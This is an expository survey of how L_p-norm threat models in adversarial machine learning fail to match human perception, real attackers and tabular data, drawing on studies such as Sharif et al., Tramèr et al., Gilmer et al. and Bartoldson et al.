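A threat model that treats all directions alike also treats all coordinates alike, since reordering coordinates or flipping their signs preserves Euclidean length. L_1 and L_∞ budgets treat all coordinates alike but not all directions. The "yes" entries in the last column no longer hold once pixel values must stay within their legal range. With an L_∞ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, an attacker can move a mid-grey pixel value by up to 8 either way, but can only brighten a black one. The available perturbations therefore depend on the image, and differ between a photograph of the night sky and one of fog.

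Muthukumar and colleagues call the L_p threat model isotropic and global, meaning that how threatening a perturbation is depends only on its size, not on its direction or the input. The model is global, but "isotropic" is confusing because it normally means the same in all directions, which is true only of L_2. The researchers define a direction as a vector of Euclidean length 1. On CIFAR-10, such a vector has an L_∞ size of 1 if it points along a single pixel value, but only 0.018 if it spreads equally over all 3,072. Its L_1 sizes in the same two cases are 1 and 55. An L_∞ budget therefore lets the attacker go 55 times as far, in Euclidean distance, along a diagonal as along an axis, and an L_1 budget does the reverse.

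Their objection does not depend on the word. They want a threat model that separates a perturbation that changes the true label from a harmless one of the same size, and no L_p norm, including L_2, does that. Their other term, "task-agnostic", describes this limitation better. A norm with unequal weights only partly answers the objection, because every norm gives δ and −δ the same size, while brightening a region may be harmless even when darkening it is not.

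### A symmetric set and a lopsided attack

Equal limits on the dimensions do not lead to equal damage, because the attacker chooses the perturbation based on the model. For example, if a linear classifier has weights (3, 1) on its two features and gives an input a score of 1.2, the attacker has to lower the score by more than 1.2 to flip the decision.

With an L_∞ budget of 0.4, the attacker lowers the score by 1.6, and the first feature accounts for 1.2 of that. The first feature's share is larger under the other norms, at 90% under L_2 and 100% under L_1. In a deep network, the attacker likewise gains most from the input dimensions where the gradient is largest.

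An otherwise identical classifier with weights (1, 3) would be just as vulnerable as this one under every L_p norm. An L_p test can therefore show how much a model relies on features that an attacker can change, but not whether those are the features a real attacker could change most easily.

Now let the two features have different limits, with the same average.

| Limit on feature 1 | Limit on feature 2 | Largest drop in the score | Decision |
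|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.6 | flips |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.7 = 1.0 | holds |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 3 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.2 | flips |

The average limit is 0.4 in all three rows, so the average alone does not determine whether the classifier is robust. At this average, the decision holds only if the limit on the first feature is below 0.2. The L_∞ norm describes the first row. The other two rows need a weighted norm, which gives each feature its own budget.

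For d features with limits ε_i, the largest change in the score is the sum of ε_i|w_i|. That sum equals d × (average limit × average |w_i| + covariance), where the covariance between ε_i and |w_i| is positive if the larger limits fall on the larger weights. The covariance is 0 in the first row, −0.3 in the second and +0.3 in the third, so the largest change is 2 × (0.4 × 2 − 0.3) = 1.0 in the second row and 2 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.3) = 2.2 in the third. A uniform budget sets the covariance to zero, which overstates the danger if attackers can mostly change features that the model hardly uses and understates it if they can mostly change features that the model relies on.

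### Uniform in which units?

Suppose the first feature is a length in metres and the second a duration in seconds. If we record the length in centimetres instead, its numerical value is multiplied by 100, so we reduce its weight from 3 to 0.03 to give every object the same score as before. But with the same L_∞ budget of 0.4, the attacker can now lower the score by only 0.03 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.412, which is too little to change the decision.

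If a length is recorded in centimetres instead of metres, a budget of 0.4 allows it to change by 4 millimetres instead of 40 centimetres. The new limits on the two features are (0.004, 0.4) when written in metres, and the original limits are (40, 0.4) when written in centimetres, so both become non-uniform when the unit changes. A budget is uniform only relative to a choice of units, and features such as lengths and durations have no natural common unit. This also applies to L_2, which is unchanged by rotation but not by stretching one axis. Multiplying every feature and ε by the same factor does not change which perturbations are allowed, as when researchers write ε as 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale.

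Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, give a formula that shows how much this can matter. They study linear models that predict a number from normally distributed features, under an attack of size r in any norm. If E is the model's ordinary mean squared error and ‖w‖_* is the dual norm of its weights, the error under attack is

E + r²‖w‖_*² + 2√(2/π) · r‖w‖_* · √E.

Changing an input's units leaves E alone, since the predictions stay the same, but it changes ‖w‖_*. Suppose the weights are (3, 1) with the first input in metres, E = 1, and the L_∞ attack has size 0.4. The error under attack is then 6.1. If the first input is measured in centimetres and the attack size stays at 0.4, the error falls to 1.8. A reader who saw only these two numbers would think the second model was far more robust.

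They also count an attack as small only if r is much less than the average size of a data point, measured in the attacker's norm. With 3,072 independent features of variance 1, the typical Euclidean length is about 55, so an L_2 budget of 1 is under 2% of it. If each feature instead has a variance of 1/3,072, the typical length is about 1, and the same budget is about equal to it. This comparison corrects for the overall scale of the data but not for features measured in different units. Recording lengths in centimetres makes the average data point larger, so the budget of 0.4 becomes a smaller fraction of its size, but the attacker can still change the duration by as much as before.

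Image pixel values share one scale, but software usually normalises them before passing them to the model, by subtracting each colour channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.20 for red and 0.25 for green and blue, on the 0-to-1 scale. An L_∞ budget of 0.1 on the normalised values then allows a change of 0.020 in red and 0.025 in green and blue. A uniform limit of 8/255 on the original values becomes 0.157 for red and 0.125 for green and blue after normalisation. Applying 8/255 directly to the normalised values is a bigger mistake, because the attack can then change red by only 1.6 steps of an 8-bit file, and green and blue by 2, instead of 8.

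Other changes of coordinates mix the dimensions. Suppose two neighbouring pixel values change by a and b, each limited to ε in absolute value. The same change can be described by u = (a + b)/√2, which measures how much the pair brightens together, and v = (a − b)/√2, which measures how much the contrast between them changes. This is a rotation, so an L_2 budget looks the same in both descriptions. The L_∞ limit becomes |u| + |v| ≤ √2 · ε, which is an L_1 limit on the new coordinates. An attacker who can change each pixel independently by up to ε therefore has to divide a shared budget between brightness and contrast. An L_∞ threat model gives every pixel value the same separate limit, but it does not give u and v separate limits.

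### How many dimensions the attacker can reach

Even with the units fixed, the harm a budget can do depends on how many dimensions the attacker can change. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured this by running PGD on three ordinarily trained networks, for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image they picked a random subset of the pixel values and allowed the attack to change only those. If the attacker can reach k of the d dimensions, they found that for p > 1 the success rate depends almost entirely on one number,

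ε · (k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Under L_∞, q is 1, so an attacker who can change only a tenth of the pixel values needs ten times the budget to do equally well. Under L_2, q is 2, and the attacker needs only about 3.2 (√10) times the budget. If an attacker controls 50 of a system's 500 inputs with an L_∞ budget of 0.1, we can estimate the danger by testing an attack on all 500 inputs with an L_∞ budget of 0.01.

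The formula follows from the dual-norm rule for linear classifiers, with the norm taken over only the weights the attacker can reach. A random subset of k of the d weights contains, on average, a fraction k/d of the sum of |w_i|^q, and taking the q-th root gives the factor (k/d)^(1/q). For the weights (3, 1) and an L_∞ budget of 0.4, an attacker with one randomly chosen feature moves the score by 1.2 or 0.4. The average is 0.8, which is half of the 1.6 possible with both features, as the formula predicts. For L_2 the root makes the formula approximate, so it predicts an average dual norm of 2.24 for one random feature when the true average is 2. With thousands of pixel values, the norm varies much less from one random subset to the next, and in the experiments the curves for different subset sizes nearly coincided after rescaling.

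On these networks, the success rate dropped sharply only once the attacker could reach less than about 10% of the dimensions. This is consistent with the formula, which allows for a loss of reach at every step, because undefended networks are so easy to fool that an attacker can lose most of that reach and still succeed. The success rates also count images that the network got wrong without any attack. For the ImageNet network, which has an accuracy of 73%, these make up over a quarter of the images.

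L_1 is an exception because 1/q is 0, so the formula predicts that the number of dimensions the attacker can change makes no difference. Godfrey and colleagues found this roughly true when the attacker could change a substantial share of the pixel values, but not for small subsets. An L_1 attacker wants the single largest weight, and a small random subset probably won't include it. If the weights follow a normal distribution, their estimate implies that an attacker who can change 78 of MNIST's 784 pixel values keeps about 77% of the full reach, compared with 32% under L_2 and 10% under L_∞. They call the assumptions behind the estimate crude, and it overcorrected for small to medium subsets. They also suspect that their L_1 attack was weak at large budgets. When they changed one pixel value per step, the theoretically correct choice, the attack failed on ImageNet, probably because 16 steps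 can change at most 16 of 150,528 values.

Godfrey and colleagues take the result as support for Goodfellow and colleagues' locally linear explanation of adversarial examples. The result fits less well with a rival account based on the geometry of high-dimensional space. Godfrey and colleagues derive a prediction from a 2019 paper by Shafahi and colleagues that the number of reachable dimensions should not matter under L_2 and L_∞. They do not call the mismatch a contradiction, because the paper's argument rests on a series of inequalities and was not meant to predict success rates.

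The formula applies only to dimensions chosen at random. In the two-feature example, an attacker who can choose which feature to change always changes the first and moves the score by 1.2, which is 50% more than the formula's 0.8. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that most attacks restricted to a subspace use one chosen more carefully than theirs, and that some subspaces probably give a higher success rate. If an attacker controls 50 inputs of a real system, which inputs they are may matter more than how many there are.

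What an L_1 or L_2 budget allows also depends on image resolution. Copying each pixel of an image and its perturbation into a 2 × 2 block does not alter the picture or the visible change, but it quadruples the perturbation's L_1 norm, doubles its L_2 norm and leaves its L_∞ norm unchanged. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 input, so allowing the same average change per value would take an L_2 budget 7 times as large and an L_1 budget 49 times as large. The customary L_2 budgets, 0.5 and 3.0, come close to that ratio, but the customary L_1 budgets, 12 and 40, fall far short. Spread evenly, the L_1 budgets allow a change of one 8-bit step per value on CIFAR-10 and only 0.07 of a step on ImageNet.

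A claim that larger images are easier to attack is therefore incomplete without a norm. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* reports that on VegSeed, one of its image datasets, the average mean squared error of an untargeted attack fell about fifteenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels a side. Mean squared error is the squared L_2 size of the perturbation divided by the number of pixel values, which rose 39-fold. The attacks on the largest images therefore changed each pixel value much less on average, but their L_2 size was roughly 1.6 times as large.

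## Where does equal treatment of pixels go wrong for images?

An L_p budget limits how much the pixel values change, regardless of where the changes fall or what pattern they make. People look at edges, shapes and objects, so the perturbation set excludes changes they find harmless, such as a small shift of the whole picture, and includes some that make the picture show something else.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small L_p distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Some images that look like x lie farther than ε from it, so attackers can use harmless-looking images that the defender never prepared for. Images within ε of x can also look different from it, so adversarial training can teach a model to label images differently from people.

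Researchers knew early on that L_p norms might not match human vision. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) mentions the mismatch but calls it a technical point "of little importance in practice". In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), Sen, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found 27 that used pixel norms in attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

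### Harmless changes outside the set

Shifting a picture by one pixel can change the values next to an edge by the full contrast across that edge. If the picture shows a fence of alternating black and white vertical bars, each one pixel wide, a one-pixel sideways shift leaves the fence looking the same but changes every value from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, the largest change possible under any L_p norm.

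Sharif and colleagues report the sizes of the changes to two 32 × 32 photographs that Engstrom and colleagues had slightly shifted and rotated until a network mistook a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. In each photograph, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values changed. The L_2 size was at least 15.83 and the L_∞ size was at least 0.87, both roughly 30 times the customary CIFAR-10 budgets.

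Adding 0.05 (about 13/255) to every value of a CIFAR-10 image makes the picture slightly brighter. This change exceeds the L_∞ budget of 8/255, and its L_2 size of 2.8 is more than five times the L_2 budget.

Raising ε enough to include such changes would make the test meaningless. At an L_∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. The shifted dog would need a budget of at least 0.87. Models trained against L_∞ attacks are still vulnerable to small rotations and translations, as *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes, citing Engstrom and colleagues.

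### When do people notice a change?

Sen and colleagues tested whether any L_p norm predicts when a person first notices a change to an image. Participants viewed 299 × 299 pixel photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just notice a difference. Two perturbations of each photograph came from FGSM and PGD attacks on a network, and eight others changed a chosen set of pixel values by one 8-bit step per key press. In four extra trials, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20, and the researchers kept only the 42 of 68 participants who stopped within two steps of that point every time.

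Two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount have the same size under every L_p norm. If any of these norms matched human perception, people would notice both perturbations at the same step. The experiment therefore directly tests whether treating all coordinates equally matches human perception, without needing the right p or ε.

In the cat image, the median participant noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at step 62 and a change to 288 red values around the eyes at step 37. Colour also mattered. In the panda image, a change to 288 scattered red values took 57.5 steps to notice, while a change to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels took 31.

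On the panda image, the median participant noticed a change to a central square of 101 × 101 pixels after 6 steps but needed 9.5 steps to notice the same change to the whole picture. Changing more values never makes a perturbation smaller under an L_p norm, so if the norm matched perception, people would notice the change to the whole picture at least as soon. Sen and colleagues suspect that the panda's black and white fur made the square's outline stand out.

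No value of p fitted the data, although L_3 came closest. Three alternatives also failed:

- earth mover's distance, which measures the work needed to turn one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's;
- structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure;
- the distance between the two images inside a neural network's last hidden layer.

The experiment used only three photographs, and participants could return to the original for comparison, which a person inspecting real inputs often cannot do. A smaller experiment in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) supports the same conclusion. Twenty people picked the five images closest to a source image from a set of up to 20, and on average more than one of their choices differed from the L_1 ranking.

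### Changes inside the set that alter the label

A person can notice a change to a picture and still name the same object. Robust accuracy requires only that the correct label stays the same, so a perturbation within the budget is a more serious problem when it changes what people say the picture shows than when they merely notice it.

Sharif and colleagues tested for this with 399 people in three online studies, one each for L_0, L_2 and L_∞. They asked separate groups to choose which of ten labels best described each image, reasoning that if the groups disagreed about an image and its altered version, the two could not look alike. They did not ask people to rate similarity because two images can be similar in many ways. One group saw unaltered MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, another saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered to fool both the network and people. The L_p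 changes were small in both cases. The networks were the adversarially trained ones of Mądry and colleagues, among the most robust at the time. Each participant labelled 25 images.

Changing about 4% of a digit's pixels, or roughly 31 of 784, was enough to reduce people's accuracy on MNIST to 3%. Sharif and colleagues stress that this does not mean that previously published adversarial examples are perceptible. The budget permits label-changing perturbations, but an attack that searches only for a network's mistakes may not find them.

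Distances between MNIST digits made L_∞ look safer than L_1 and L_2 at first, but they don't account for the images an attacker can create between those digits. In the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow compared digits from different classes and found a 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L_2 and 19.9 apart in L_1. Changing every second pixel of a digit by 0.25 leaves it readable but has an L_2 size of 4.95 and an L_1 size of 98, so under both norms this harmless change is larger than the distance between the 7 and the 9. Under L_∞, the change has a size of 0.25, while the 7 and the 9 are 0.996 apart, almost the maximum.

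Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, created such images from 100 MNIST test digits. For each digit, they rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits from other classes until they found a close match, then changed the test digit to look more like it. Their L_0 version kept only the parts of the change that seemed necessary, an average of 25.9 pixels. Their L_∞ version moved every pixel towards the other digit by up to 0.3, the budget Mądry and colleagues used to train their MNIST network. Forty people then labelled the results.

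In the paper's summary table, the L_0 changes altered the label people gave in 55% of cases and the L_∞ changes in 21%. The paper's text also reports that, with a 70% threshold for agreement, people agreed on a new label for 48 of 100 images after the L_0 changes and 14 of 100 after the L_∞ changes.

Jacobsen and colleagues then checked whether six models gave the same new labels as people. On the successful L_∞ images, five models never did, and the sixth did once. On the L_0 images, the models agreed with people between 27% and 58% of the time. The undefended model also never agreed with people on the L_∞ images, and its 54% agreement on the L_0 images was about the same as that of some defended models, so these results did not show that robustness training had caused the failure.

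The same five researchers repeated the comparison with a different undefended network in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). The table compares each model's robust accuracy, measured against the original labels, with how often it agreed with people on images whose label had changed. The L_0 attack used to measure robust accuracy could change 25 pixels.

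| Model | Robust accuracy, L_0 | Agrees with people, L_0 | Robust accuracy, L_∞ at 0.3 | Agrees with people, L_∞ at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| L_0 defence (sparse Fourier transform) | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% |
| ABS (analysis by synthesis) | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% |
| L_∞ adversarial training | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% |
| L_2 adversarial training | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% |

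The two models with high L_∞ robust accuracy never agreed with people on the L_∞ images, and every defended model did worse than the undefended one. But the samples are small. Only 21 L_∞ images changed label, so the undefended model's 33% is seven images. The comparison also depends on the choice of undefended network, since the 2019 one scored 0% on the same test.

Jacobsen and colleagues use an example to show how a model can be robust and still wrong. Their classifier first rounds every pixel value to 0 or 1. Most MNIST values are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding removes most L_∞ perturbations below 0.5, and the classifier looks very robust. But suppose an attacker turns a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes with a brightness of 0.45. A person sees a 4, but rounding erases the new strokes, so the classifier still outputs 1.

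### Why no single budget avoids both errors

Suppose the nearest image with a different true label is at distance 4 from x, while a harmlessly altered version of x is at distance 6. A model trained to be robust only up to a distance below 4 may misclassify the harmless version. A model that is robust up to 6 must wrongly give the image at distance 4 the same label as x. Tramèr and colleagues show that this conflict arises wherever the distance measure places some image with a different label closer to x than one with the same label. They call the first kind of error excessive sensitivity and the second excessive invariance.

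In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an L_2 perturbation of size 19, while random noise of the same size is hard to see. An L_2 budget of 19 or more allows both changes. The customary ImageNet budget is 3.0, so the example shows a flaw in the norm rather than in current ImageNet tests.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance without this flaw is as hard as the classification task itself. Such a distance would place every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. One stored example of each class would then be enough to classify every new image correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. The proof does not rule out imperfect distances that fail less often than L_p norms, such as the Projected Displacement model of Muthukumar and colleagues or distances learned from human judgements.

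A model can do well on test data while ignoring the feature that determines the label, as Tramèr and colleagues show with a constructed task. The true label is +1 or −1. Feature 1 is always half the label, so an attacker has to change it by more than 0.5 to change the true answer. Feature 2 is +1 or −1 and matches the label barely more than half the time in general. In the training and test data, it matches about 95% of the time (for one setting of the task), because the people who built the dataset removed unusual examples.

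A classifier that uses only feature 2 is therefore about 95% accurate, and no L_∞ perturbation of up to 0.99 can change its answer. But an attacker with that budget can always flip feature 1, and with it the true label, so the classifier can be made wrong on every input. The task also has many weak features that ordinary training relies on, which leaves an ordinary classifier open to perturbations far too small to change the true label. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels plays the role of feature 2 on MNIST. It helps identify 8s, and an L_∞ perturbation of 0.4 does not remove that signal.

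Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks against L_∞ attacks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often a network agreed with people on the new label. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended one. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks trained with large budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

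Certificates have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues (2019) proved that their network gives the original label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under every L_∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on 100 digits altered automatically within that budget. People gave 37 of them a new label, but the network kept the original label on 96 and agreed with people on only 63. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. People agreed on a new label for 88% of these, and the network agreed with people on 12%. The proof is still correct, because it covers only the original labels.

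### Do labels change at the CIFAR-10 budget?

Defenders of L_p budgets can reply that the MNIST budgets are very large and that labels should rarely change at a small enough ε. A budget of 0.3 is about 76 steps of an 8-bit file, compared with eight for the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the second claim at 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a network with a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, the best known at the time, and looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which the attack succeeded.

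Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the attacked images and rated their confidence. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid, which is 7.3% of the whole test set. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The rest showed no clear object.

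On average, the three people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images they were shown. Assuming they would also have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately estimated from their training runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic training data. The two estimates are close, but the second extrapolates far beyond any network yet trained.

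A model that sees as people do would therefore score around 90% on this benchmark. To score higher, it would have to keep the old label on images where people no longer see the original object. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing these invalid images from the test, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

The 90% figure is rough. The raters all came from the research team, and they mislabelled some of the unaltered versions of these images, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. On the other hand, AutoAttack was designed to fool the network, not the raters. An attack on a model that classifies images as people do could find more label-changing perturbations within the same budget, so the true ceiling could be lower.

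Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that attacks on networks trained for robustness fool people more easily. The share of invalid images may therefore grow as models improve. The problem also affects the training data. In one example, the weaker PGD attack used in training turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, and the network still had to learn the label "horse".

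Labels therefore rarely change for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with some exceptions. Raters judged 1,902 of the network's 2,629 errors to be valid images, so about 72% of the errors are due to the network rather than the threat model. Raising robust accuracy from 73.71% to about 90% would still be real progress, but gaining the last ten points would not.

Larger L_∞ budgets allow changes that alter which class people see in an image. Tramèr and colleagues cite Sharif and colleagues' finding that perturbations of 25/255 reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and other work that used 32/255 to turn images from one class into another. Some defences aim for robustness at 32/255, which would require them to ignore such changes. On MNIST, people gave a new label to 21% of the automatically altered digits at a budget of 0.3 and to 37% at 0.4.

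There is less evidence for ImageNet. According to work that Tramèr and colleagues cite, an L_∞ perturbation of 16/255, four times the usual budget, can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. Gaziv and colleagues found that small L_2 perturbations can also fool people on ImageNet images. Bartoldson and colleagues leave open how much this affects scores on datasets other than CIFAR-10.

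A smaller ε excludes even more of the harmless shifts and brightness changes. The same ε also has to suit every image, and Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others. An ε small enough to protect the label of a 1 that is almost a 7 is smaller than necessary for a clearly drawn 8.

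## Do real attackers face an L_p limit?

A budget that fits human vision badly could still be a good model of security if attackers had some other reason to keep their changes small. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers must make unnoticeable changes, and found no convincing case. One of them, Goodfellow, had introduced the L_∞ attack behind the panda example.

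They sort attackers by what they can submit to the system:

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input, changed so that nobody can tell | none found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | an illegal stream of a boxing match that must get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that looks real to a person | a banned visitor in disguise, walking past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
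| Content-constrained input | anything that carries the required content | spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | anything | a thief unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and an L_p budget. Those rules come closest to the first row of the table, the only row without an example. A pirate who streams a boxing match can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. These are very large changes under any L_p norm, but viewers accept them because they want to see the fight.

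Papers on small perturbations usually give the example of a stop sign with subtle alterations that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which would work against every model. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind also blows them down. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines can coat the number plate with a spray meant to overexpose photographs. The spray should also prevent a person reviewing the picture from reading the plate, whereas a subtly altered plate fools only the software.

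Attackers benefit from subtlety, since a change that few people notice may keep working for longer and is easier to deny. But subtlety is only a preference, and an attacker whose small change fails can make a larger one or start from another input. Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios rough sketches, and a single good example would refute the claim that the first row is empty. Their argument against the L_p ball would still hold, because many changes that people barely notice lie outside the ball.

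They also tested an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L_∞ attacks, the best defence on that dataset at the time. They changed only background pixels, those more than two pixels from any bright part of the digit. The digits stayed readable, but the network got all of them wrong. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

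### Attacking without any perturbation

An attacker can also submit ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences make this attack easier by raising the error rate on unaltered inputs. If a defence raises that rate from 5% to 13%, the attacker needs about 8 tries on average instead of 20. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence with more test errors should count as less secure unless its designers can show that their attackers face the L_p limit.

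Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors here, and the paper includes his reply. He argued that security depends on how easily attackers can find errors and repeat them, which a test set does not measure. The single-step L_∞ attack produces one predictable point per image, and most undefended models are very likely to misclassify it. He concluded that designers should estimate how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison he cites, a defended model did better overall than an undefended one only if an attacker using the assumed L_∞ threat model was present at least 7.1% of the time.

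The two positions are compatible if L_∞ attackers exist, because a designer can then use the 7.1% figure to judge when the defence is worthwhile. The figure doesn't help if the attackers are people who film television screens.

Gilmer and colleagues exempt some older security research from their criticism, including work on spam filters that limits the attacker to a small L_0 change. They accept that limit because the work gives a realistic reason for it, such as Biggio and colleagues' point about how many words a spammer can alter. Gilmer and colleagues also praise a spam filter built to withstand deliberate misspellings, which spammers were using at the time.

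They reject the same L_0 limit for malware. A malware author doesn't start from a randomly chosen malicious file and can change any number of the features a detector reads, as long as the program still works. They accept that an imperfect detector may still be useful if it relies on features that are hard to change.

### Changing the features and changing the object

A loan classifier reads a row of numbers describing an applicant. An L_p perturbation changes the row directly, but a real applicant can only change it indirectly, by changing something in the world or forging a document. A procedure φ turns the object z, here the applicant and their documents, into the row x = φ(z). An attacker who perturbs the features can choose any x + δ within the budget, but one who changes the object can only produce a row φ(z′), where z′ is the new object.

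For an image file, changing the features and changing the object are nearly the same attack because the attacker can set every pixel value. For other data, the two can differ greatly. Many rows x + δ describe something impossible, such as an applicant aged 18 with 25 years in the same job. Conversely, a single change to the object can change many features by a large amount. Some viruses encrypt their harmful code and randomise the routine that decrypts it, so two copies can have very different bytes and do the same thing.

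A small change to the features can also stop the object from working. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a detector for web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency. One of its features records whether the page calls the hashing function that mining requires. Changing that feature from 1 to 0 has an L_0 size of 1, but the page can then no longer mine unless the attacker can call the function under another name.

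Many security features are also easy to change in one direction only. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker can easily remove a digital signature from a malicious program but can hardly add one from Microsoft. Adding unnecessary libraries to a program is easier than removing the ones it needs. Every norm gives a change and its opposite the same size, as it does for brightening and darkening part of a picture.

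Pierazzi and colleagues, whose work Chen and colleagues summarise, therefore put their constraints on the object. For example, altered malware must keep its function and still look plausible. This is more realistic than an L_p ball, but it makes the attacker's problem harder to write down. PGD needs a projection at every step, and there is a formula for projecting onto an L_p ball but not for projecting onto the set of programs that still run.

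### What the ball contains when the data are a table

Suppose a lender's records cover ages from 18 to 78, incomes from $0 to $1,000,000 and 0 to 10 dependents. Researchers usually rescale each numerical feature so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. An L_∞ budget of 0.05 then allows changes of up to three years in age, $50,000 in income and half a dependent.

None of these limits describes an applicant's real options. An applicant can't become three years younger, although a forger might claim to be. The budget allows an income of $30,000 to change to $80,000 only because one millionaire in the records stretched the scale. The number of dependents must be a whole number, so the budget allows no valid change to it.

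Categories cause a different problem. The standard one-hot encoding gives each possible value its own entry and sets one entry to 1 and the rest to 0. With four kinds of employment, a change from the second to the third turns (0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 1, 0). A change between any two categories has an L_∞ size of 1, an L_2 size of about 1.41 and an L_1 size of 2.

For one-hot features, an L_∞ budget below 1 allows no real change of category, but it allows rows such as (0, 0.7, 0.3, 0), which describe no applicant. At a budget of 1, the attacker can change every category at once. An L_1 budget works better, because changing k categorical features uses exactly 2k of it, so it limits how many can change. It still allows fractional rows, and it counts a change of email provider the same as a change of marital status.

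In *Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) give the attacker an L_1 budget for numerical features and a separate L_0 budget for the number of categories changed. They add a third limit because some changes that satisfy both budgets are implausible. In their loan data, changing an 18-year-old's family status from "child" to "parent" alters only one category, but the records contain hardly any 18-year-old parents, so a reviewer or an anomaly detector might reject the application.

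Their third limit extends the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations, to data with categories. For numerical features, the size of a perturbation is √(δᵀV⁻¹δ), where V is the features' covariance matrix. Suppose age and years in work are each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a distance of 1.03. Raising age by 1 and lowering years in work by 1 gives 4.47, because people who are older than average rarely have less experience than average. Every L_p norm gives the two changes the same size.

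### What a benchmark of attacks on tables found

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five attacks from image research on four kinds of model and eleven tabular datasets. On two of the datasets that include categories, Adult (census records) and Compas (criminal-justice records), the L_∞ attacks FGSM, BIM and PGD consistently succeeded more often than DeepFool and C&W, which look for a small L_2 change. On a third, Electricity, nearly every attack succeeded almost every time.

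He and colleagues suggest that L_∞ attacks can make targeted changes to critical features without keeping the overall perturbation small. Another possible explanation is the encoding. The Adult dataset has 6 numerical features and 8 categorical ones, which become 99 entries after one-hot encoding. An L_∞ attack can therefore change 105 entries at once, 94% of which are parts of categories. The benchmark's budgets run from 0.01 to 1. Below 1, the ball contains no valid record with a different category, and at 1 it contains every possible record. The C&W attack also ran for only ten steps per search phase, so it may have been weak for that reason alone.

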